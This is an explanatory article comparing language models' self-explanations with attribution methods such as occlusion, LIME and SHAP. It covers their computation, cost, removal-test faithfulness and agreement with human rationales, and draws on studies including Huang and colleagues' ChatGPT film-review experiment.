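# Self-explanations compared with SHAP and other attribution methods: cost, plausibility and faithfulness

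## Attribution methods, self-explanations and the three standards

Feature attribution and self-explanation are two ways of finding out which parts of an input led a language model to its answer. A feature is any part of the input that can receive credit for the output, such as a word, a sentence, or a loan applicant's income in a table. An attribution method scores each feature from outside the model by its effect on the output. Most of these methods re-run the model on altered inputs and compare the results. A self-explanation is the model's own statement of what its answer was based on, written when a user asks for it.

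Attribution methods are older than self-explanations. Researchers built them for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories and return only a label, perhaps with a probability. A language model that follows instructions can also explain its answer in writing, which takes little more computation than the answer itself. An attribution for the same answer may require running the model thousands of times. It is hard to determine whether self-explanations can replace attributions in practice, because researchers rarely know the true explanation and so can't score either one against it.

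### One film review

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave that year's version of ChatGPT a sentence from a film review: "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education." They asked for an importance score for every word and punctuation mark, from −1 (negative sentiment) to 1 (positive), and then a sentiment label and a confidence between 0 and 1. ChatGPT gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75 each, "Offers" and "rare" 0.5 each, and everything else 0. It labelled the review positive, with confidence 1.0.

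That list of scores is a self-explanation. An analyst using an attribution method calculates the scores instead of asking the model for them. With occlusion, the simplest method, the analyst deletes "education", runs the model on the rest of the sentence and records the new confidence. If it drops from 1.0 to 0.9, "education" scores 0.1. The analyst then repeats this for each of the other words. With LIME, the analyst deletes random sets of words, leaving fragments like "Offers rare of education", and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on many such fragments. SHAP also uses fragments, but its scores must add up to the difference between the model's confidence on the full review and its confidence on a review with no words. If the model's confidence in "positive" were 0.5 with no words, the nine SHAP scores for this review would sum to 0.5.

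ChatGPT's own scores sum to 2.5, which cannot correspond to its confidence because confidence cannot exceed 1. Since the two kinds of score are on different scales, a comparison has to rely more on which words score highest than on the size of the scores.

### How the attribution methods compute a score

Occlusion scores a feature by how much the output changes when that feature alone disappears. For a word w in a text x,

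a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

where f is the model's output, either the probability of the label or, as with ChatGPT here, a confidence that the model writes out as a number. A text of n words needs n + 1 runs, one for the intact text and one for each deletion. An early treatment, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), applied the same idea to words, to phrases and to units inside the network, and added a search for the smallest set of words whose erasure changes the model's decision.

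Even this simple method can be applied in different ways. Huang and colleagues delete the word, while Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, replace it with a placeholder to keep the sentence grammatical. The model receives a different text in each case, so the score can differ.

Occlusion also removes words one at a time, and the effect of removing two words together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes several words at once. LIME makes many copies of the text, drops a random set of words from each, and runs the model on every copy. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so a copy missing one word counts for more than a copy missing ten. Then it fits a linear formula to the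 weighted results. The formula adds a constant to a coefficient for each word present, and each word's coefficient is its score. A cap on the number of words with non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short enough to read.

LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal weights. It is also local, meaning that its formula approximates the model near this one text, so a word that matters here may matter little in another review. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is strongly non-linear even in that neighbourhood, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully, although the analyst can measure how badly the formula fits. The running time depends on how many copies the analyst asks for and how long the model takes to process each one. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction by a random forest (a classifier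 that pools many decision trees) took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one by Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair division of a payoff that several players earn together. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated the features of an input as the players and the resulting change in the classifier's prediction as the payoff. In words: start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output moves when each one arrives. Do this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average of the movements it caused. In symbols, for feature i,

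φ(i) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. Here n is the total number of features, s is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since those members can be ordered in s! ways and the features after i in (n − s − 1)! ways. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S.

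Part of the appeal of the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem. It is the only way of assigning scores that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the whole change in output, features with identical effects score the same, a feature that never changes the output scores 0, and the scores for the sum of two games equal the sum of the scores for each. These are conditions for a fair division, which may or may not be what someone wants from an explanation.

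An exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset of the features. Each feature is either in or out, so n features have 2^n subsets. The nine words and marks of the film review give 512, and twenty features give 1,048,576. In general, no subset can be skipped, because a model may respond to one particular combination in a way that can't be inferred from its outputs on all the others. Going through the orders one by one would take far more computation, since twenty features have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Neither method is feasible for large inputs, and the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* recommends averaging over a random sample of orders instead.

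SHAP is the family of estimation methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on this foundation in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given only the features in S. In practice, an analyst approximates this by filling in the missing features with values from other data and averaging the outputs. A single subset can therefore require several model runs, and the total depends on how many subsets and fillings the analyst samples.

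Lundberg and Lee also found that if LIME's linear fit uses one particular set of weights, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that uses this result, works on any model. LIME favours copies close to the full text, whereas Kernel SHAP gives as much weight to copies that are nearly empty. With twenty features, a copy that keeps one feature and a copy that keeps nineteen each have a weight of 0.05 in Kernel SHAP, while a copy that keeps ten has a weight of about one millionth.

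### "Great" or "superb"

An example small enough to work through by hand shows how much these differences matter. A model outputs 1, for "positive", if a review contains "great" or "superb" or both, and 0 otherwise. The review here contains both words.

When occlusion removes "great", "superb" is still there, so the output stays at 1 and "great" scores 1 − 1 = 0. "Superb" likewise scores 0. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that neither word affected the answer.

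The Shapley value averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "great" is added first, the output rises from 0 to 1, so "great" gets 1. Adding "superb" then changes nothing, so "superb" gets 0. In the other order, "superb" gets 1 and "great" gets 0, so each word averages 1/2. The formula gives the same score for "great" by adding the change from the empty text (1) and the change when "superb" is already present (0), each with a weight of 1/2.

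LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the versions of the text. Each of the two words can be present or absent, which gives four versions. If all four carry equal weight, the best linear fit gives each word a coefficient of 1/2. If the full text has weight 1, each version missing one word has weight 0.5, and the version missing both has weight 0.1, the coefficients fall to 0.2. As the weighting concentrates further on texts close to the original, they approach 0, the value that occlusion gives.

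A language model that followed this rule and was asked for its reasons might write that the review is positive because it contains the word "great". That explanation is correct, though limited, since "great" was enough by itself for a positive label.

| Approach | What it reports | "great" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Change in output when this word alone goes | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Average change when this word arrives, over all orders | 1/2 | 1/2 |
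| LIME, equal weights | Slope of the best linear fit over all four versions | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME, weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | Slope of the best linear fit close to the full text | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Smallest erasure that changes the label | The fewest words one must delete | included | included |
| One possible self-explanation | A reason sufficient for the label | named | not named |

Each row is the right answer to a different question. Even though the rule is fully known, "the true attribution" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the question. A self-explanation that disagrees with occlusion may be wrong about the model, or it may be a good answer to a question about something occlusion does not measure.

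None of these questions is simply better than the others. If the model instead needed both "great" and "superb" to output 1, the Shapley values would still be 1/2 and 1/2, so a reader who has only those numbers cannot tell which rule the model follows. Occlusion distinguishes the two rules, giving each word 0 under the first and 1 under the second, but its scores then sum to 0 or 2 when the output changed by 1. The methods can even give scores with opposite signs. One of Lundberg and Lee's examples is a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, removing the cough raises the score from 2 to 5, so occlusion gives the cough −3. The cough's Shapley value is +1, the average of its effect when added before the fever (+5) and after it (−3).

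Shapley values also depend on what counts as removing a feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argued against one-at-a-time methods with almost the same example, the logical expression "1 OR 1", where hiding either value leaves the result at 1. In their set-up, each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/8, because a hidden value is treated as unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1. With both values hidden, the result is still 1 three times out of four, an average of 3/4, which leaves 1/4 for the two features to share. In the film example, a removed word is absent and the output starts from 0, so the words share the full 1.

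### Forms of self-explanation

A self-explanation follows no fixed procedure, and its form depends on what the user requests. A full list of word scores, as in the film review above, is closest to what an attribution method returns. Huang and colleagues worried that few people could produce such a list for their own judgements, and that the unnatural format might distort the result, so they also asked for a top-k list, which contains only the k most important words. For a review saying that a film takes the viewer "inside the rhythms of its subject", ChatGPT listed "rhythms", "experience" and "watch".

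Unless asked for another format, a chatbot usually explains its answers in prose. When a user asked whether a review of one of the *Lord of the Rings* films was positive, ChatGPT said it was and cited phrases such as "gorgeously elaborate" as signs of admiration. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls such free text a natural language explanation and notes that it may contain information that is not in the input. This extra information makes the explanation easier to follow but harder to test, because a tester cannot delete it from the input. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, is also free text, but developers introduced it mainly to improve the answers.

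In a counterfactual explanation, the model edits the input in a way that is supposed to change its answer. Doi and colleagues give the example of "I hate waking up early", which a model labels negative, and the counterfactual "I love waking up early". For the same sentence, a one-word list would be "hate", and a redaction, in which the model rewrites the input with the important words blanked out, would omit "hate". The edit should be small, because a model could change the label of any review by writing a new one. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores such edits on whether they flip the model's prediction, how close they stay to the original, and how much they overlap with the words that people mark as reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a version in plain prose, where the model states what it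 would have predicted if the customer had written "not very useful".

Any of these can come before the answer or after it. In what Sun calls explain-then-predict, the model first writes an explanation and then answers from the input and the explanation together. In predict-then-explain, it answers from the input alone and then explains that answer. Only an explanation written first can influence the answer, for better or worse. An explanation written afterwards is at best an accurate report of how the model reached the answer. The order also affects which prompt an attribution method should be run with. Huang and colleagues treat a model under two different prompts as two different models, so they compute occlusion and LIME under the same prompt that produced the self-explanation.

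Attribution methods are commonly called "post hoc", but the term does not distinguish them from self-explanations, which are also post hoc in the ordinary sense when they follow the answer. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for explanations computed after training for a model that was not designed to be explainable. It contrasts these with intrinsic explanations, which follow from the model's structure, as the path through a decision tree does, and it puts self-explaining models in a separate class. Attributions and self-explanations differ in their source, since an attribution is calculated from the model's outputs for altered inputs, while a self-explanation is itself an output of the model.

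A model explains its answer using the same weights that produced it, so in principle everything that produced the answer is available to it. But as Madsen and colleagues point out, developers train models on explanations written or approved by people who could not see the model's inner workings. This training therefore rewards explanations that look right.

### Cost, plausibility and faithfulness

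Cost is the easiest standard to apply. Its basic unit is the model call, one run of the model on one input. For the nine features of the film review, occlusion takes 10 calls, exact Shapley values take at least 512, one for each subset of features, and LIME takes as many as the analyst chooses. A self-explanation that arrives in the same reply as the answer takes no additional call. It does lengthen the reply, so cost should also be measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words by which companies usually price model use. If the instructions and the review come to 210 tokens, ten occlusion calls process about 2,100 input tokens, while the self-explanation takes 210 plus several dozen output tokens for its scores. The choice of features matters more than these differences, since a text of 400 words in 20 sentences has 2^400 subsets of words but only about a million subsets of sentences.

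Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with human judgement. Some researchers ask people to rate explanations. Others compare the words an explanation names with a human rationale, which is the set of words that people marked as the reason for the label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets with human rationales and scores the overlap in several ways. If a person marked "rare", "entertainment" and "education" in the film review and the explanation named only the last two, then all of the words it named were marked, and it found two thirds of the marked words. The harmonic mean of those two proportions, the F1 score, is 0.8.

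Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation. If the explanation misstates how the program reached its prediction, it may well be worse than none. They argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and need no explanation. They would also keep correct labels out of the test, since an explanation should account for a model's errors as well as its successes.

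A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting the answers that came with highlighted content words, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than reject a method over a single counterexample.

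Since nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, tests of faithfulness work through its behaviour. The most common are removal tests, which delete the features that an explanation names and measure the change in output. DeYoung and colleagues define two quantities. Write r for the named words and f for the model's output for the label it originally chose:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

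sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. It should also have low sufficiency, because a low value means that those words are enough to support the prediction by themselves. Suppose a model gives the film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the explanation names "entertainment" and "education". The probability is 0.60 without those words and 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. Either number can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident when the named words were removed.

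An explanation that scores every word, as LIME's does, doesn't specify how many to remove. DeYoung and colleagues either remove the average number of words that people marked in the same dataset, or remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and average the results. Without such a rule, an explanation could do well by naming most of the text.

Other forms of explanation need different tests. For a counterfactual, the tester gives the edited text back to the model in a new session and checks whether the label changes. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) call this a self-consistency check in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* and also apply it to word lists and redactions. For free text, Sun describes a test that inserts a word into the input. If the insertion changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

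One weakness of removal tests is that the sentences they produce can be unlike anything the model normally receives. The tests also depend on a view about which question an explanation should answer. In the "great or superb" model, a self-explanation that names only "great" gives a true and adequate reason for the answer. Its sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect, but its comprehensiveness, the other half of the standard test, is also 1 − 1 = 0, the worst that any explanation of this review can get. Naming both words raises comprehensiveness to 1 and leaves sufficiency unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg trace tests of this kind to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is false here.

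## ChatGPT's word scores against occlusion and LIME on film reviews

The film review with nine scores comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which appears to be the first to compare self-explanations directly with attribution methods. They asked ChatGPT to score the words of 100 reviews, computed occlusion and LIME scores for the same reviews, and compared all three sets with removal tests. The three performed about equally. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the likely reasons for the tie still apply to newer models.

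### The experiment

The reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences rated from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Huang and colleagues counted ratings above 0.5 as positive and drew 100 sentences at random. They stopped at 100 because of OpenAI's fees and rate limits, and because the full set of runs took around half an hour per sentence.

The study used four prompts, two for explain-then-predict and two for predict-then-explain. In each pair, one prompt was for scoring every word, and the other was for listing only the top k words, with k set to roughly a fifth of the words in the sentence. All four prompts included a note that the sentence need not make sense, because ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify the fragments that occlusion and LIME require.

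Asking for an explanation seems to have made ChatGPT's labels less accurate. It got 92% right when it gave only a label and a confidence, 88% when it also scored the words afterwards, and 85% when it scored them first. With the top-k lists, accuracy fell to 83% and 80%. Each percentage point is one review, so the gap between 85% and 88% could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that word scores poorly summarize how a review conveys sentiment, and that predictions based on them suffer. That cannot explain the drop in predict-then-explain, where the label comes before the scores. If that drop is real, the longer instructions must have caused it.

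The self-explanations also apply only to the less accurate classifiers. Each prompt counts as a different model, so ChatGPT's word scores explain the classifiers that were right 85% or 88% of the time. An analyst could run LIME directly on the classifier that was right 92% of the time.

### Scores on five tests

The test definitions come from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022), which applied them to an older classifier. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averaged here over every number of words from none to all. The flip rate is the share of reviews whose label changes when the top-scoring word is deleted. The flip fraction is the share of words that must be deleted, starting with the highest-scoring, before the label changes. The rank correlation compares the order of the scores with the order of the changes in confidence when each word is deleted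 alone.

| Prompt and method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Flip rate (higher is better) | Flip fraction (lower is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-then-predict: occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Explain-then-predict: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Explain-then-predict: ChatGPT's scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
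| Predict-then-explain: occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Predict-then-explain: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Predict-then-explain: ChatGPT's scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 | −0.01 |

No method is clearly best. LIME has the best sufficiency under both prompts, ChatGPT's own scores are best or tied for best on comprehensiveness, and occlusion has the highest flip rate. The margins are small; for example, flip rates of 0.18 and 0.16 differ by two reviews.

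The table also lacks a row for random scores, so it does not show whether any of the three methods beat chance. Zhou and Shah included random scores when they tested RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained to classify reviews from the same collection. They found a comprehensiveness of 0.682 for LIME, 0.509 for occlusion and 0.218 for random scores. ChatGPT's figures run from 0.15 to 0.27. ChatGPT's explanations may have been no better than random, but this comparison cannot prove it, because RoBERTa outputs a probability while ChatGPT writes down a number, and the two scales differ.

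The results differed slightly when Huang and colleagues removed only the top k words. Removing LIME's choices lowered confidence by 0.17 and 0.18 under the two orders, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for ChatGPT's lists. ChatGPT's lists had the best sufficiency, but only by 0.01. One would expect this pattern if ChatGPT named enough words to justify the label but left out others that supported it equally well, as in the explanation that names "great" and omits "superb".

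### Different words, similar scores

Although the three methods scored alike, Huang and colleagues found that every pair, including occlusion and LIME, disagreed strongly on which words mattered.

They measured agreement between the explanations with six statistics from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to hold the same position. If one method's top three words are "rhythms, experience, watch" and another's are "experience, rhythms, film", feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. Other statistics check whether the signs match, or compare the order of features the user cares about. None of them compares the raw scores, because 24 of the 25 data scientists Krishna and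 colleagues interviewed said raw scores from different methods are not comparable.

Of those 25 people, 21 had run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction in their work. Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on a neural network that sorted news texts by topic. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which is low, although two random orderings of a text of average length (about 44 words) would agree at only about 0.02. Agreement was much higher on photographs divided into large patches, where LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top features. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

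A self-explanation isn't wrong just because it differs from LIME's, since occlusion's explanations differ from LIME's too. Huang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why such different explanations scored so similarly. All three methods may be mediocre, with much better explanations still undiscovered, or the tests may not distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

### Twenty minutes per explanation

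The methods differed most clearly in how long they took. LIME's standard software runs the model on 5,000 altered copies of a text. Huang and colleagues cut this to ten copies per token, an average of 183 calls, and each explanation still took about 20 minutes. At that rate, 5,000 copies would have taken about nine hours per review. Occlusion, which needs about 19 calls for a review of average length, would have taken about two minutes. ChatGPT gave its own scores in the same reply as the label.

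Part of LIME's 20 minutes went to generating word scores that Huang and colleagues discarded. ChatGPT produced these scores for each fragment because every call had to repeat the prompt under study. The reduced number of copies also makes LIME's fitted coefficients noisier, so ChatGPT tied with a weaker LIME than the standard one. Huang and colleagues conclude that self-explanations could be a substitute for LIME that takes less computation. That follows only if the tie is real, and later work on matching database records found a large gap in faithfulness.

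### Round confidences and words that made no difference

A removal test needs an output that changes when words are removed. Huang and colleagues could not access ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so they used the confidence it stated in its reply. This was nearly always a round number such as 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, and it often stayed the same when a word was removed.

ChatGPT gave a confidence of 0.90 to "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." Deleting "ever" left it at 0.90, and deleting "greatest" as well lowered it to 0.80. It was still 0.80 when only "One of the , movies ." remained. Deleting "One", which carries no sentiment, then caused the largest drop in the sequence, to 0.50, where the confidence stayed until only a comma was left.

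Under the explain-then-predict prompt, occlusion gave a score of exactly 0 to 82.6% of words, which leaves about three words with a nonzero score in an average review of 18 words. Under predict-then-explain, it gave 54.5% of words a score of 0. ChatGPT's own scores also had many ties, with an average of only 2.72 different values per review in explain-then-predict and 5.69 in predict-then-explain. Huang and colleagues broke ties at random, so chance largely decided which words they removed and when.

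The researchers tried to get finer-grained scores by showing ChatGPT worked examples with values such as 0.825 for "great" and 0.033 for "the". In the next review, ChatGPT gave "great" 0.825 again, and gave 0.033 to "the" and ten other words, including "absolute" and "top". Its scores were therefore at least partly copied from the examples.

The rank correlations in the table cannot show which method works better on ChatGPT. Occlusion should get a 1 on this test, because its scores are the same changes in confidence that the test compares them with. It got 1.000 on RoBERTa, but 0.00 and −0.02 on ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the ties, though ties may not be the whole reason, because with three untied words out of 18, random tie-breaking should still leave a correlation of about 0.4.

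ChatGPT's stated confidence could stay the same after a word is removed for two reasons. Rounding could hide a real effect, for example if its certainty fell from 0.93 to 0.91 and it wrote 0.9 both times. Or ChatGPT could have filled in the missing word from context, so that removing it had no effect. Huang and colleagues think that people would behave the same way, and they blame the tests rather than the model. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a stable prediction can also be read as evidence against the explanation, because if the label stays the same without the words an explanation names, those words may not have been its true basis. That inference is weak when a review contains several words that would each be enough to produce the label.

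Newer models also round their confidence scores. In *Beyond 0–100* (2026), Dai and Wang asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100 on knowledge and mathematics questions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its scores. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those.

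Token probabilities can partly correct for rounding. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used just eight confidence values on a version of the same film review collection, and that more than half of its answers had a confidence of 95%. They refined these values using the probability the model had given to each possible digit. Suppose it writes "95" after giving the tens digit a 0.8 chance of being 9 and a 0.2 chance of being 8, with the 5 certain. The refined confidence is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 5 = 93. Across four datasets, this produced at least 630 distinct values per dataset, compared with at most 12 for the written numbers, and needed no extra model calls. They used the method to decide which answers to reject, but it would also make smaller changes detectable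 in a removal test. It requires token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Methods that are themselves removal tests

Even with finer confidence values, removal tests would still favor occlusion, because occlusion is itself a removal test on single words. Zhou and Shah prove that no explanation can beat occlusion on the flip rate or the rank correlation. Occlusion's top word is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the output most, so deleting that word is the most likely to flip the label.

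Zhou and Shah ask why, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, one shouldn't search directly for the ranking of words that scores best on both. Their program builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On RoBERTa, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020 in slightly less time than LIME, which reached 0.682 and 0.033.

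Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, draw a harsher conclusion. They argue that a removal test measures how closely one attribution method resembles another, and they show that the choice of test can decide the winner. They compared occlusion with two other methods on a film review classifier:

- When the test deleted words, occlusion won with 0.541, ahead of 0.477 for Marg and 0.466 for HEDGE.
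- When it replaced words with likely alternatives, Marg won with 0.391, ahead of 0.378 for occlusion and 0.324 for HEDGE. Marg computes its own scores from likely alternatives.
- When it overwrote the unimportant words with a padding symbol, HEDGE won with 0.978, ahead of 0.935 for occlusion and 0.928 for Marg. HEDGE computes its scores with that symbol.

Zhou and Shah reply that an explanation can be built to do well on a removal test and still be a good one. They took reviews with random labels, inserted a word such as "excellent" or "terrible" that gave the label away, and trained a model on the result. Their search always ranked the inserted word first, as did occlusion and LIME. When the clues were small substitutions spread across the text, such as "the" for "a", the search found 60% of the clue words, against 63% for LIME and 65% for SHAP. Explanations that do well on removal tests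 therefore identify the real cause more reliably when that cause is simple.

In the ChatGPT experiment, this circularity puts the self-explanations at a disadvantage, assuming ChatGPT does not arrive at its scores by deleting words. It also makes occlusion's only lead, on the flip rate, uninformative, because occlusion would lead there even if it were a poor explanation.

### Fragments unlike the training data

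Deleting words can leave a fragment that no one would write, such as "Of the , movies ." When a model's confidence drops on such a fragment, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that this common form of the objection to deleting words fails. For one particular trained model, they say, the output changed because the words changed, and asking how it would have responded if such fragments had been familiar is asking about a different model.

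Another version of their objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in that data, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the model's random initial weights. An explanation or test score that relies on those outputs partly reflects the accidents.

Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on fragments too. They added copies of the training texts to every batch, with most of the words removed and the labels unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on fragments rose by up to 22.9 points. Scores on the removal tests changed a great deal. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36 points. Much of the original score apparently came from the model's erratic behaviour on fragments.

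Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that the retrained classifier is not the deployed one, which is the one an auditor needs to know about. They use the model without retraining it and compare each explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The random sets produce text that is just as broken, so an explanation gets credit only for doing better than them. They also run every test twice, once deleting the remaining words and once replacing them with words from other texts.

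The deletion and replacement versions of the test can give opposite results. In one case, Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the explanation ranked words by the model's attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes as the model processes the others. This ranking beat the random sets 86% of the time under deletion but 43% under replacement. Across seven models, four datasets and two attribution methods, nearly a third of the combinations did worse than random under deletion. Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between the two versions as strong evidence and a gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes a related correction for differences in how much information the methods remove during a test.

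Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose building the remedy into a language model from the start. They define an attribution as faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when the input changes, and if the model's training covered that kind of change. SHAP and occlusion usually fail the second condition on an ordinary language model, because the random words or blanks that replace missing text are unfamiliar to it. Madsen and colleagues trained their model, Steerling-8B, to restore words hidden behind a mask symbol, so a masked word is a normal input for it.

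This proposal answers the objection about unnatural inputs but not the one about circularity. Steerling scores a word by how much the output changes when the mask replaces it, which is occlusion with a familiar blank. The scores therefore always predict the effect of masking one word, but they can fail to predict the effect of masking two. In the "great or superb" model, each word would score 0, but masking both would change the output from 1 to 0. The proposal also does not help with a commercial chatbot, because outsiders cannot check which alterations its training covered. The training text probably contained many typing errors and cut-off sentences, so a review with one word missing may be familiar enough.

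## Agreement with the words people highlight

Removal tests score an explanation against the model's behaviour on altered text. Some datasets also include human rationales, the words that people marked, and an explanation's overlap with these words measures its plausibility. This method needs no altered inputs, and it avoids the round-number confidence scores and broken text fragments that caused problems in the ChatGPT experiment.

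Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, compare human rationales with self-explanations and with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that works backwards through the network. They have since rewritten the paper under another title, with newer models, a third task and a more cautious conclusion. In both versions, the models' self-explanations agree fairly well with human rationales on film reviews and much less on harder texts. In the 2024 version, LRP hardly agrees with human rationales at all, partly for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

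### Film reviews, forced labour and climate claims

The film reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Huang and colleagues also used. For each of 263 sentences, about eight people chose a label and then marked the parts that supported it. Brandl and Eberle kept only the marks of those who chose the right label, and set the threshold for counting a word as highlighted at half the annotators. Two native speakers per language marked the words in another 250 sentences and their Danish and Italian translations.

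The second task uses 989 news articles, averaging about 945 tokens, in which annotators marked evidence of forced labour. The International Labour Organization defines eleven warning signs, and Brandl and Eberle used the four most frequent, including excessive overtime. The third task, claim verification, is new in the latest version. Two students and one of the researchers read 102 claims about climate change, each with five statements from Wikipedia, and marked the words that supported or contradicted the claim.

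The latest version tests Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models with public weights. Each model answered first, and if the answer was right, the researchers asked the model to list the words in the text that supported it. The scores therefore don't cover explanations of wrong answers, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness tests to include.

### Cohen's kappa

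Two people who mark words at random will still agree on many of them, mostly by leaving the same words unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of words on which the two agree, including words that neither marked. p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each marked as many words as it actually did, but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and values between about 0.4 and 0.6 conventionally count as moderate.

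The earlier film review has nine items, counting words and punctuation marks. A person marked "rare", "entertainment" and "education", and the explanation included only the last two. The two selections agree on eight of the nine items, so p_o = 8/9, or 72/81. By chance, both would mark an item with probability 3/9 × 2/9 = 6/81, and both would skip it with probability 6/9 × 7/9 = 42/81, so p_e = 48/81. Kappa is then (72 − 48) / (81 − 48) = 24/33, or 0.73.

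The same pair had a similar F1 score of 0.8. However, an explanation that named all nine items would still have an F1 of 0.5 but a kappa of 0, which is why Brandl and Eberle chose kappa.

### Agreement by task

| Text | Kappa between people and self-explanations, 2024 version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
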